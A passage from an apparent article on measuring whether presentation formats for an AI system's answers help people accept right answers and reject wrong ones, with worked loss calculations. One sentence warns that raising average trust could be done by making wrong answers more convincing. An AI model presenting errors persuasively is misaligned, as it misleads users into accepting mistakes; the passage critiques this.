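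Average trust doesn't show whether people trust the right answers. Suppose 80% of answers are correct, and people rate every answer 7 out of 10 for trust. With a different format, they rate correct answers 8 and wrong ones 3. The average is still 7 (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3), but people can now tell correct answers from wrong ones. A company trying to raise the average could do so by making wrong answers more convincing.

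### When equal accuracy conceals different losses

Even the share of correct decisions (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one) can mislead. Suppose a system whose answers are correct 80% of the time could present them in either of two formats, A and B.

| Result | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people accept | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong answers that people accept | 80% | 40% |
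| Right answers rejected, per 100 answers | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 16 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, per 100 answers | 80 | 80 |

Both formats produce 80% correct decisions, but people using format A accept twice as many errors. If rejecting a right answer costs 1 unit and accepting a wrong one costs 5, the average losses per answer are:

- Format A: 0.16 × 5 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.84
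- Format B: 0.08 × 5 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.52

Format B is better whenever accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a truth. Format A would be better if the reverse were true, as it might be when someone ignores a correct warning about a gas leak. Researchers should therefore decide how harmful each mistake is for each kind of question before they see the results.

Format B's benefit also has to outweigh any extra reading time. If one unit is worth £1, format B saves 32p per answer, which equals about 77 seconds of reading at the earlier value of 25p a minute. The fourth sample answer takes about 38 seconds longer to read than the first. That extra time would be worthwhile if the answer changed people's decisions as much as format B does, but no experiment has tested whether it would.

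The better format can change as a system improves. If accepting a wrong answer counts as a loss of 5 and rejecting a right one counts as a loss of 1, format B has the lower average loss only when more than about 4.8% of answers are wrong. This assumes that people keep accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates. For a system that is wrong 2% of the time, the average loss per answer is 0.13 with format A and 0.19 with format B, because most of the extra answers people reject with format B are right.
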